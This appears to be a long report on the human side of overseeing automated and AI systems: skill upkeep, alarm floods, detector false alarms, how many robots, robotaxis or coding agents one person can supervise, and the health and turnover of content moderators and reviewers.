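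Seven 8-hour shifts come to 56 hours, about a ninth of a full-time quarter. If practicing for a ninth of the time is enough to keep skill steady, an hour of practice must add about eight times as much skill as is lost in an hour without it. The rule sets the hours without relying on any such estimate, and the annual test shows whether they were enough. An operator could also spend all 56 hours watching a plant that runs normally, so practicing for abnormal events is at least as important as time on shift.

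Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This rule ensures some recent experience with the type, but it doesn't measure how much of each flight the pilot flies by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training because it was concerned about a rise in manual handling errors. Three years later the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who use and monitor automation stay proficient in manual flight. The agency also had no good way to find out how often pilots flew manually.

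The claims office could adopt a rough version of the reactor rule. If a claim takes ten minutes to decide from scratch, a minimum of 56 hours a quarter is 336 claims, or about five a day, and a colleague would cover the queue during that time. A reviewer who missed the minimum would work under supervision for a time, and every reviewer would take a yearly test without the AI. Gan and Gan suggest all three requirements for checking work in general, with the minimum set by how many errors reviewers must be able to catch.

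### Live practice and simulation

Deciding those 336 claims by hand gives a reviewer the full range of ordinary cases, including odd ones that no trainer would think to invent. This need not harm customers, because the AI can prepare its own answer in the background and the company can look into any disagreement before sending a letter. Medicine rarely has this option. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as randomized trials indicate, a doctor practicing without it may miss one that the AI would have caught. Many observational studies have found no such benefit, so the size of this harm is uncertain too.

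Reviewers learn about rare mistakes slowly from live practice. At an error rate of 1%, the AI would get three or four of those 336 claims wrong, and the reviewer may never find out which ones unless someone else checks them. A simulated session can include 20 of the AI's past mistakes in an afternoon and show the reviewer the right answer after each. Reactor operators practice emergencies on simulators for a similar reason, because real emergencies can't be arranged for training.

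In 2011, William McGaghie and colleagues combined studies from medical education and found that simulation with deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat a defined task and get feedback, taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. Gan and Gan point out that each task needs its own check of whether such exercises cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. Scores from a session full of errors will also overstate the reviewer's ability, because people find errors more easily when errors are common.

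A company would therefore do well to use both live cases, for breadth, and simulated ones, for failures that seldom occur. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for hospitals. They suggest scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and tracking performance with and without it separately. If a company records only the combined performance of reviewer and AI, that figure will hold steady or rise even as the reviewer's own contribution shrinks.

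## How much one person can watch: control rooms and remote operators

Even a skilled, well-rested overseer can handle only so much at once. On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed production at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing in with no way out. The overflow reached the flare system, where a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The explosion injured 26 people and caused about £48 million in damage.

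In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, criticized the plant because it had too many alarms, they were poorly prioritized, and the displays did not help the operators understand what was happening.

Engineers call this an alarm flood. By a common definition, a flood starts when an operator receives more than 10 new alarms in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the work equally, each received 125 alarms per 10 minutes.

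### How many alarms an operator can handle

EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of an industry guide usually called EEMUA 191. Together with the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682, it sets the benchmarks that most plants use. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three set the most an operator can manage at a long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour. That figure is based largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees, so it is closer to a rule of thumb than a measured human limit.

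Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from a supplier of control systems, lists typical targets, along with the levels at which a plant should act.

| Measure, per operator | Target | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | under 12 | over 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | about 5% | over 15% |
| Share of alarms that come from the ten most frequent | 1% to 5% | over 20% |

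EEMUA recommends fewer than one alarm per 10 minutes in normal operation, but many plants exceed that rate. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the recommendation, and another quarter had one or two alarms per 10 minutes. *Chemical Engineering* reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry, and that an operator may cope with 10 alarms in 10 minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple.

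Adding an alarm to a digital control system costs almost nothing, but people have to meet to decide whether to remove one. The standards define an alarm as a signal that requires the operator to do something. A team that usually includes an operator, a process engineer and a control engineer reviews every alarm to find those that don't meet this definition. For each one, they ask what would happen if nobody responded, what the operator should do, and how long the operator has to do it. If there is nothing for the operator to do, they delete the alarm or send it to a log. Otherwise they set its threshold and priority, and write down why.

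A team of four that spent five minutes reviewing each of a plant's 3,000 alarms would need 250 hours of meetings. That is 1,000 hours of staff time, or about half a year's work for one person, not counting the time to change any settings. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and that organizations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant. A quicker first step is to fix the few alarms that go off most often. If ten alarms produce a fifth or more of the total, an engineer can eliminate many needless alarms in a day by repairing a faulty sensor or adjusting a threshold.

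### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

An organization can relieve its reviewers in a similar way by having software flag the AI outputs that look wrong. Take 1,000 drafts, 10 of them wrong, and a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average it flags 9.5 of the wrong drafts and 49.5 of the 990 correct ones. That makes 59 flags, of which about 16% are real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

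pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the error rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The table uses the same detector throughout.

| Error rate (p) | Errors per 1,000 drafts | Flags per 1,000 drafts | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 68% |
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 59 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 51 | 2% |

This is a good detector, with a d′ of 3.29, well above the claims reviewer's 2.32. Most of its flags in the lower rows are false because so many of the drafts are correct. At an error rate of 1%, it would have to cut its false alarms to just under 1% of correct drafts, without losing any hits, for half of its flags to be real.

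The flags still save a lot of work. With 400 drafts a day and an error rate of 1%, the claims reviewer would receive about 24 flags, or three an hour, which leaves 20 minutes for each flag instead of 72 seconds for each draft. About one flagged draft in six would be wrong, compared with one in a hundred of all drafts, which should also make errors easier to spot. But about one wrong draft a week would go out unreviewed.

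The reviewer may not use those 20 minutes, because people tend to ignore warnings that are usually false. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A reviewer who did the same, and opened 16% of the flags at random, would see only one or two of the ten errors. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) had 32 students steer while watching for system failures, with the help of imperfect automation. Automation that raised false alarms hurt their performance more than automation that missed failures. False alarms made the students less inclined to act on an alarm and less willing to trust that nothing was wrong when no alarm sounded.

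However, Wickens and colleagues later found no such effect among air traffic controllers. They examined 495 real warnings of possible collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centers with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they were ignoring the true ones or reacting more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. They were following the traffic themselves, so they could judge a warning quickly. A claims reviewer who gets a flag with no explanation can't, so the software should at least point to the figure or clause that triggered it.

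### Fan-out

A control-room operator usually watches one plant or part of one. With robots, drones or vehicles, the employer also decides how many machines to give each person. In the early 2000s Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and colleagues, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, estimated this number, which they called fan-out, with a simple formula:

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

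Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working again. If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the person can attend to nine other robots while the first one runs, for a total of ten.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that each robot needs attention exactly when the person becomes free. In practice, two may need it at once, while at other times none does. The table shows average results when robots need attention at random times and for varying lengths of time, with the same averages of nine minutes and one minute.

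| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before the person starts on a request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes |
| 7 | 64% | 1 minute |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes |

With ten robots, each request waits twice as long as it takes to handle. The employer may accept this if a waiting robot just stands still, but a drone running out of fuel can't wait.

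Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) simulated one person in charge of several drones. Besides time spent in queues, they counted the time the person took to reorient and to notice that a drone needed help. With these waits included, the predicted number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the largest cause. The number fell by 36% even when the drones were so automated that the person only handled exceptions.

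### Too busy or too bored

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, the personnel did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed a more general threshold, with performance dropping when a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. In the robot example, that would mean stopping at seven robots, although the formula allows ten.

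The same research group also studied supervisors with very little to do. In a four-hour simulation published in 2013, people supervised a team of unmanned vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Distraction didn't always hurt performance. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best, who scored only 1% below the best, regularly switched between the task and other things, and paid just enough attention to help when needed.

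An employer who finds a supervisor reading a magazine therefore can't conclude that the supervisor is failing or could handle more vehicles, because the idle time may be spare capacity needed for busy periods. The vehicles in the simulation also produced events that needed a response, so the study is better evidence about people who respond to prompts than about people who must notice errors without an alert.

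### The time people need to take over

When a machine asks for help, the person first has to understand the situation. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes on a monitor for between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a map. People's layouts stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, and a car at 65 miles an hour covers almost 300 meters in 10 seconds. Their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

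Taking the controls is a separate step, and people vary widely in how long it takes them. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. People who were reading at the time tended to take longer and to vary more. An employer who plans around the average would leave many people too little time. Drivers also need time to regain steady control after they take the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

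These people were sitting in, or looking at, a single car. A remote worker who looks after many vehicles may never have seen the one that needs help before, and must take in the street, the vehicle's planned movements and the reason for the request. A remote worker therefore can't be relied on to prevent a collision that is seconds away, but could help a vehicle that has already stopped or slowed down.

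### Advising a vehicle and driving it

Robotaxi companies mostly use remote staff in this second way. In 2026 seven companies described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says its specialists can only offer information or advice. The truck acts on the advice if it can do so safely, and if nobody answers, it should still be able to pull over safely. Staff at May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also advise without driving.

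Tesla's letter describes a wider role for its remote operators. As a last resort, they may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training.

Remote driving requires more staff than remote assistance. A remotely driven vehicle has no neglect time, so by the fan-out formula one person can drive only one vehicle. A remote assistant can give advice in seconds and then help another vehicle. Under California's 2026 rules, remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driver's license, though the rules set training standards for both, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and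 Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A slow connection matters much more when a remote operator steers the car than when the operator only gives advice. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, companies give average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff in the Philippines. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. When an agent only gives advice, the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines adds little to the several seconds the agent takes to look at the scene and reply.

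### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* reports that China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but that regulators have since loosened the rule. Human Progress sees Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input.

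The ratio alone can't answer that question. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy for 70% of their shift, 70 agents could answer about 5,900 requests an hour, which is one for every four miles driven, or two or three per ride. The true rate may be far lower, but none of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent has answered.

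Waymo's agents answer requests from cars rather than watch them, so 43 cars per person is not an oversight ratio. The agents wait in a common pool, take a request from whichever car needs help, and return to the pool. An overseer who had to notice errors would need to watch the cars that aren't asking for help, and could cover far fewer cars.

Four of the letters give details of working hours.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Shifts and breaks |
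|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Typically 9 hours; staff can log out for a break when tired |
| Tesla | Advise, change the route, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas and California | 7.5 hours of active work; two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch |
| Aurora | Advise | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12 hours; lunch and additional breaks |
| May Mobility | Advise, or approve the vehicle's proposal | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes; 10 minutes' break for every 75 worked, and a 30-minute lunch |

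Shifts range from under 8 hours to 12, and no federal standard governs them. Waymo's agents can easily take breaks because the software passes the next request to someone else. But the company measures agents by how long they take to handle a request, which may discourage a careful second look.

Training also varies by company. Motional's program takes about 60 days. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, has them practice on recordings of real events, and recertifies them every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certification at once and has to retrain. Waymo sends collisions and other complex events to a senior team in the United States. May Mobility turns interactions that could have gone better into training simulations.

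The work is likely to get harder as the vehicles improve. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, such as something blocking a lane. That share is now about 6%, because the cars can now get around them. The remaining requests are those that engineers have not yet managed to automate, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

### Wrong advice and missing requests

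All seven companies gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites a case in which a Waymo car did not. Federal investigators found that the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The report raises two possibilities: that the agent lacked a US driver's license, which Waymo does not require of its staff in the Philippines, or that the agent saw outdated images. The remedy depends on the cause, since requiring a license would not fix delayed images. In either case, a remote agent who cannot steer the car can still cause a dangerous maneuver, and a car that requests help because it is unsure may be unable to tell whether the advice is safe.

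Remote advice also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. The incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. But an agent who only answers requests can't stop a car that enters a closed road after mistaking it for an open one, so someone or something else has to watch for errors of that kind.

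### When everyone asks at once

Pooling operators greatly shortens the wait for help. Suppose ten people each look after seven of the robots from the earlier example, and a request waits about a minute on average. If the same ten people share all 70 robots and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait drops below five seconds. This is one reason a large fleet needs fewer people per vehicle than a small one.

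The calculation assumes that the robots run into trouble independently. In December 2025 a power failure put out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for a response and added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

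If 1,000 cars had asked for help within the same minute, and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would have needed about seven minutes to answer them all. To answer them all within 30 seconds, Waymo would have needed 1,000 agents, nearly all of whom would have been idle on an ordinary day. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents helped them mattered. An agent who sees one car at a time can't tell which to move first.

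Stopping and waiting is safe for one car but can be a hazard when hundreds do it together. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings, who now directs a center at George Mason University, sees the outage as evidence that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. California's new rules cover part of this. Companies must now answer calls from police and other emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, and local officials can order vehicles out of an area. A person still has to answer the call, and in an emergency that person may have many cars to deal with.

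Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they have too much to do, it brings in more people, transfers work to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders.

### Supervising several AI agents

Someone who runs several coding agents works much like a remote assistant. The agents work by themselves until they have a question or finished work to review. The fan-out formula gives a first estimate of how many agents one person can manage. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its output takes 5 minutes to check, one person can keep up with five agents. If the person also needs 3 minutes to recall what the agent was supposed to do, the number falls to three and a half.

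Greater independence raises the number of robots one person can handle, because a longer trip doesn't usually make the next instruction take longer. But a coding agent that works for two hours instead of 20 minutes may leave six times as much to check, in which case interaction time rises to 30 minutes and fan-out is still five. A person who runs 20 such agents without ever making them wait can check about a fifth of what they produce. A manager who assigns 20 agents to one person has therefore decided, perhaps without saying so, to leave most of the work unread. That may be acceptable if the organization has the person check the riskiest fifth, or has software that reliably checks the rest.

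The alarm benchmarks give a rough way to judge whether a person is getting too many permission prompts. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described clicking every 10 seconds, which means 60 prompts in 10 minutes, six times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. A prompt is usually simpler than a refinery alarm, so the same limit may not apply, but approval fatigue suggests that some limit exists. An organization can ask the same questions about each type of prompt as it would about an alarm. If nobody can describe a case in which the person should refuse, or the person couldn't recognize one, the system should log the request instead of asking for approval.

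Agents also request help only with problems they have noticed, which leaves out hidden defects like those in *Looks Fine to Me*. Supervising several agents by answering their questions has the same gap as supervising cars that way, so somebody needs time set aside to inspect work that came with no questions.

A paused coding agent usually causes less trouble than a stopped robotaxi because it doesn't block a street, and its requests can wait overnight if the deadline allows. But when an agent is changing a live system, stopping halfway may do more damage than finishing. Agents that run on the same model or depend on the same service may also get stuck at the same time, as the cars did in San Francisco. An organization can prepare for this as Zoox does, by running no more agents at once than the people on duty can handle.

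## Morale, health and turnover: what content moderation shows

A workload that someone can manage for a shift may still wear them out over a year. Most experiments on AI oversight are too short to show this. The best long-term evidence comes from content moderators, the tens of thousands of people who check posts, images and videos for online platforms. Like the claims reviewer, they judge one item after another against a set of rules, often after software has flagged it. But some of the items show murder, suicide or child abuse, so an employer who wants to learn from moderators' experience has to separate the harm caused by that material from the harm caused by the way companies run the job.

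### The moderator's job

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision. At that pace, a moderator working eight hours without a pause would make 960 to 2,880 decisions, compared with the claims reviewer's 400. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (Mihalache and Szostak, 2025) describes the work as highly repetitive, with strict targets for speed and accuracy and little control over how to meet them. Moderators often have to open several windows to look up a policy or a user's history. They also get more of the ambiguous cases as software takes over the clear ones.

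Platforms usually hire moderators through outsourcing companies. They still largely decide the rules, tools and performance measures, according to UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, which draws on a survey of 206 moderators and more than forty interviews. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, and that people watched at two or three times normal speed to keep up. Many moderators said that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. These bonuses reward faster checking, the opposite of what a bonus for catching planted errors does. At some companies, moderators who misjudged a disturbing video had to watch it again until they got it right. The union is campaigning for better conditions, and its interviews can't show how common these practices are.

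### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

The most detailed measurements of moderators' health come from Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*. They surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, mainly in Asia and Latin America. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people there who labeled data or provided technical support. The comparison group had similar pay and hours but did not expect to see disturbing material. Trained interviewers assessed both Seattle groups, in addition to the questionnaires.

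| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US labelers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | no interviews | 1 person | nobody |
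| Current mood disorder, by interview | no interviews | 3 people | nobody |

The questionnaires probably overstate how many moderators have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the cutoff, but only one met the criteria in an interview. If the questionnaire overcounted by the same ratio in the international group, about 5% of them would have PTSD instead of 26%. This estimate is very rough because the ratio depends on five people.

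The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger. Eleven of the 19 US moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 7 of the 26 people in the other group. Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that figure is based on three cases among the moderators and none in the other group, and the groups did not differ three months later. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may have been depressed already.

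The comparison group is more relevant to most employers of AI overseers because its members looked at ordinary material. Nearly a third of them scored above the cutoff for depression, and they were more likely than the moderators to drink at hazardous levels. The group was small, some members dealt with frustrated customers, and part of the study took place during the pandemic. Even so, the scores suggest that people can do poorly in this kind of screen work without seeing any disturbing content.

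### Daily exposure and weak results for support

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company in the entertainment industry. The 80% response rate makes it less likely that only unhappy people answered, a common problem with anonymous online surveys. But the company's own staff distributed the survey, and the company does not allow the researchers to share the data.

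About a quarter of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, and a third had scores that suggest clinical depression. Those who saw distressing material every day scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm. However, the two less exposed groups differed by only 0.2 points, so in this company the extra distress was almost entirely among people with daily exposure.

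People who used the company's wellbeing services were about as distressed as people who did not, although they had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from contact with other people's suffering. The services could still reduce distress if the people who used them were more distressed to begin with. In the same survey, 61% said that the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% said that it improved their mental health, but only 9% said that they took fewer sick days.

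Training people to cope has no better support so far. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators in a resilience program at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, using surveys over 18 months. Average secondary trauma stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, and burnout rose by about one point. The researchers see the steady trauma scores as a sign that the program may protect people. They all work for TaskUs, and they had no control group because they considered it unethical to withhold the program from anyone.

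Their sample also leaves out many of the people who might have fared worst. All 311 answered a second survey after 5 to 10 months in the job, so anyone who quit before then is missing. Only 131 answered a third, after 11 to 16 months. The published averages imply that the 180 who did not had averaged 19.4 for burnout in the second survey, compared with 17.7 for those who did. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, and others may have left or declined to answer. Those who remained were less burned out on average, which would make almost any program look effective.

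### The content or the job?

At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, half of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in customer support said the move had improved their wellbeing. If disturbing content caused most of the harm, people would be expected to feel worse after moving into moderation. The company's wellbeing service, which was tailored to moderators, may partly explain the improvement.

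Gauthier and colleagues compared the effects of the content and the workplace more directly. In both samples, daily hours spent on disturbing material did not predict PTSD or depression. People who thought their employer cared little about wellbeing had more symptoms of depression, though not of PTSD. But most participants spent no more than about four hours a day on such material, so the study could easily have missed the effect of longer exposure. Depressed people may also judge their workplace more harshly, and opinions of the workplace did not predict symptoms three months later.

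For *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators across Africa and interviewed 15 of them. More than half of those surveyed (55%) had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, and average distress was much higher than in surveys of moderators elsewhere. Those interviewed blamed low pay, a toxic atmosphere and expired work permits as well as the content. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, so the sample may overrepresent people with grievances.

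Among the moderators surveyed, 78% of those who had worked for Meta had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, compared with 47% of those who had worked for TikTok. But all the Meta moderators had left the job, while more than half of the TikTok moderators still had it. Former moderators were more distressed in general, so the gap may have little to do with the two companies. A single survey also can't establish whether the job did lasting damage or whether the people it hurt most were the ones who left.

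Some moderators also worry about confidentiality, a problem that has little to do with violent images. About three in ten moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey were at least somewhat concerned that the wellbeing service was not confidential, and these moderators were more distressed. One moderator told UNI Global Union that the company therapist was there only to assess whether people were still fit to work. A claims reviewer whose employer tracks every click could have the same suspicion.

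The content is still harmful, and daily exposure to it had the clearest link with distress of anything the company controlled. A claims reviewer reading about a burst pipe won't be distressed by the material, but may share moderators' rising quotas, constant measurement and distrust of their employer. Ben Richards of UNI Global Union, quoted by UN News (2026), says that people who label data for AI describe the same "extreme pressure, constant monitoring, low wages" as moderators do.

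Some people who check AI systems do face disturbing material. Red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix it, may spend hours playing an abuser or an extremist. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *When Testing AI Tests Us*, that taking an active part can cause guilt and shame beyond what viewing such material causes. The evidence on exposure and the evidence on working conditions both apply to these workers.

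### Sick leave, lawsuits and short careers

In 2023, about 400 of the 2,030 people at a Barcelona company that reviewed Facebook content were absent from work (Catalan News, 2023). Some were on sick leave for psychological trauma, and others stayed away without a medical certificate. With a fifth of its staff absent, a company has to employ five people to have four at work. This is one figure from a workplace where people watched footage of murders and suicides, so it is weak evidence of how many claims reviewers would fall ill.

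Employers may also have to pay for the harm later. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling that a moderator's mental illness was work-related, and a settlement between Meta and moderators who accused it of failing to protect them. In that 2020 settlement, Meta agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 current and former moderators in the United States, or about $4,600 each before legal fees. These claims involve traumatic content. A reviewer worn out by ordinary drafts would probably find it harder to sue, so the employer is more likely to pay to replace reviewers who quit.

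Reliable turnover rates for moderators are hard to find, but moderators at the company in Spence and DeMarco's survey had been in the role for an average of 21 months. Almost half (46%) had been there for a year or less, and only 4% for more than five years. These figures don't prove that people leave quickly, because a fast-growing company also has many newcomers. In an earlier, anonymous survey of moderators at various companies, the average was 52 months.

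### Overseers who see nothing disturbing

In earlier work, Faas and colleagues applied psychological research on what keeps people healthy and motivated in their jobs to AI oversight, and listed five features of good oversight work. The work is stimulating, with some variety and meaning. Overseers have a sense of mastery because they understand the AI and learn how well they are doing. They also have autonomy over how and when they work, connection with other people, and a tolerable workload.

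In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months to see how good a real oversight job was. Besides their normal teaching, the tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymous conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

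The tutors had plenty of autonomy and found the workload manageable, yet they called the task "boring" and "like a chore". Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors disliked the work even at five conversations a week, so cutting the quota of a claims reviewer who reads 400 drafts a day may not be enough on its own to make oversight satisfying.

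The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had criticized the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. Until someone defines an error, nobody can calculate hit or false-alarm rates, and reviewers can't know whether they are doing well. Faas and colleagues conclude that the organization has to set this standard, because no screen design can supply it.

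After the first two months, the researchers added features to the software. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Ratings of mastery then rose for seven of the eight tutors, but most still doubted that their comments had much effect, since the assistant had changed only once. Ratings of connection with other people stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, even though they liked the sharing page. The researchers suggest that the page may have made the tutors more aware of how little contact the task offered.

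Eight tutors at one university who had used the new software for about three weeks can't show how most overseers feel. They also had students to teach, which they found more meaningful. A full-time reviewer doesn't have that relief, so the same faults could do more harm.

### "AI brain fry"

In March 2026 many news outlets reported that overseeing AI was causing "brain fry", a term from the Harvard Business Review article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. They defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

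People whose AI use required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting the AI's text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of those without it. They also had 33% more decision fatigue and made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business*.

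At these rates, about 140 of every 1,000 people who use AI at a company would have experienced brain fry, and about 48 of those 140 would intend to quit. If they were only as likely to intend to quit as everyone else, the number would be 35. Brain fry would therefore account for at most 13 extra people who intend to quit, and many people who intend to quit never do.

The true effect could be smaller, because a survey at one point in time can't separate cause from effect. Someone who already dislikes the job may find AI more tiring, and someone who is short of sleep may report both fatigue and errors. Most participants used AI for their own work and had not been assigned to oversee it. BCG advises companies on how to organize work around AI, so it gains from interest in the problem. Still, the results fit the laboratory finding that monitoring is tiring. Bedard told Axios that the researchers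 started the study because they saw the problem in people known as high performers.

### How turnover weakens detection

When a reviewer leaves, the company loses what that person had learned about the AI's mistakes. Experience can matter a great deal. Among the radiologists described earlier, wrong suggestions misled the most experienced least often. If an insurance company loses an assessor who decided claims by hand for ten years, it may be unable to hire anyone comparable once its competitors have automated that work too.

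Suppose the claims office has ten reviewers. Experienced ones catch 75% of errors, and those in their first six months catch 50%. The AI gets 200 of the team's 4,000 drafts wrong each day. If the company replaces people as they leave and departures are evenly spaced, the average stay determines how many reviewers are new.

| Average stay | Reviewers in their first six months | Errors caught | Errors missed per day |
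|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 72.5% | 55 |
| 2 years | 25% | 68.8% | 62 or 63 |
| 1 year | 50% | 62.5% | 75 |

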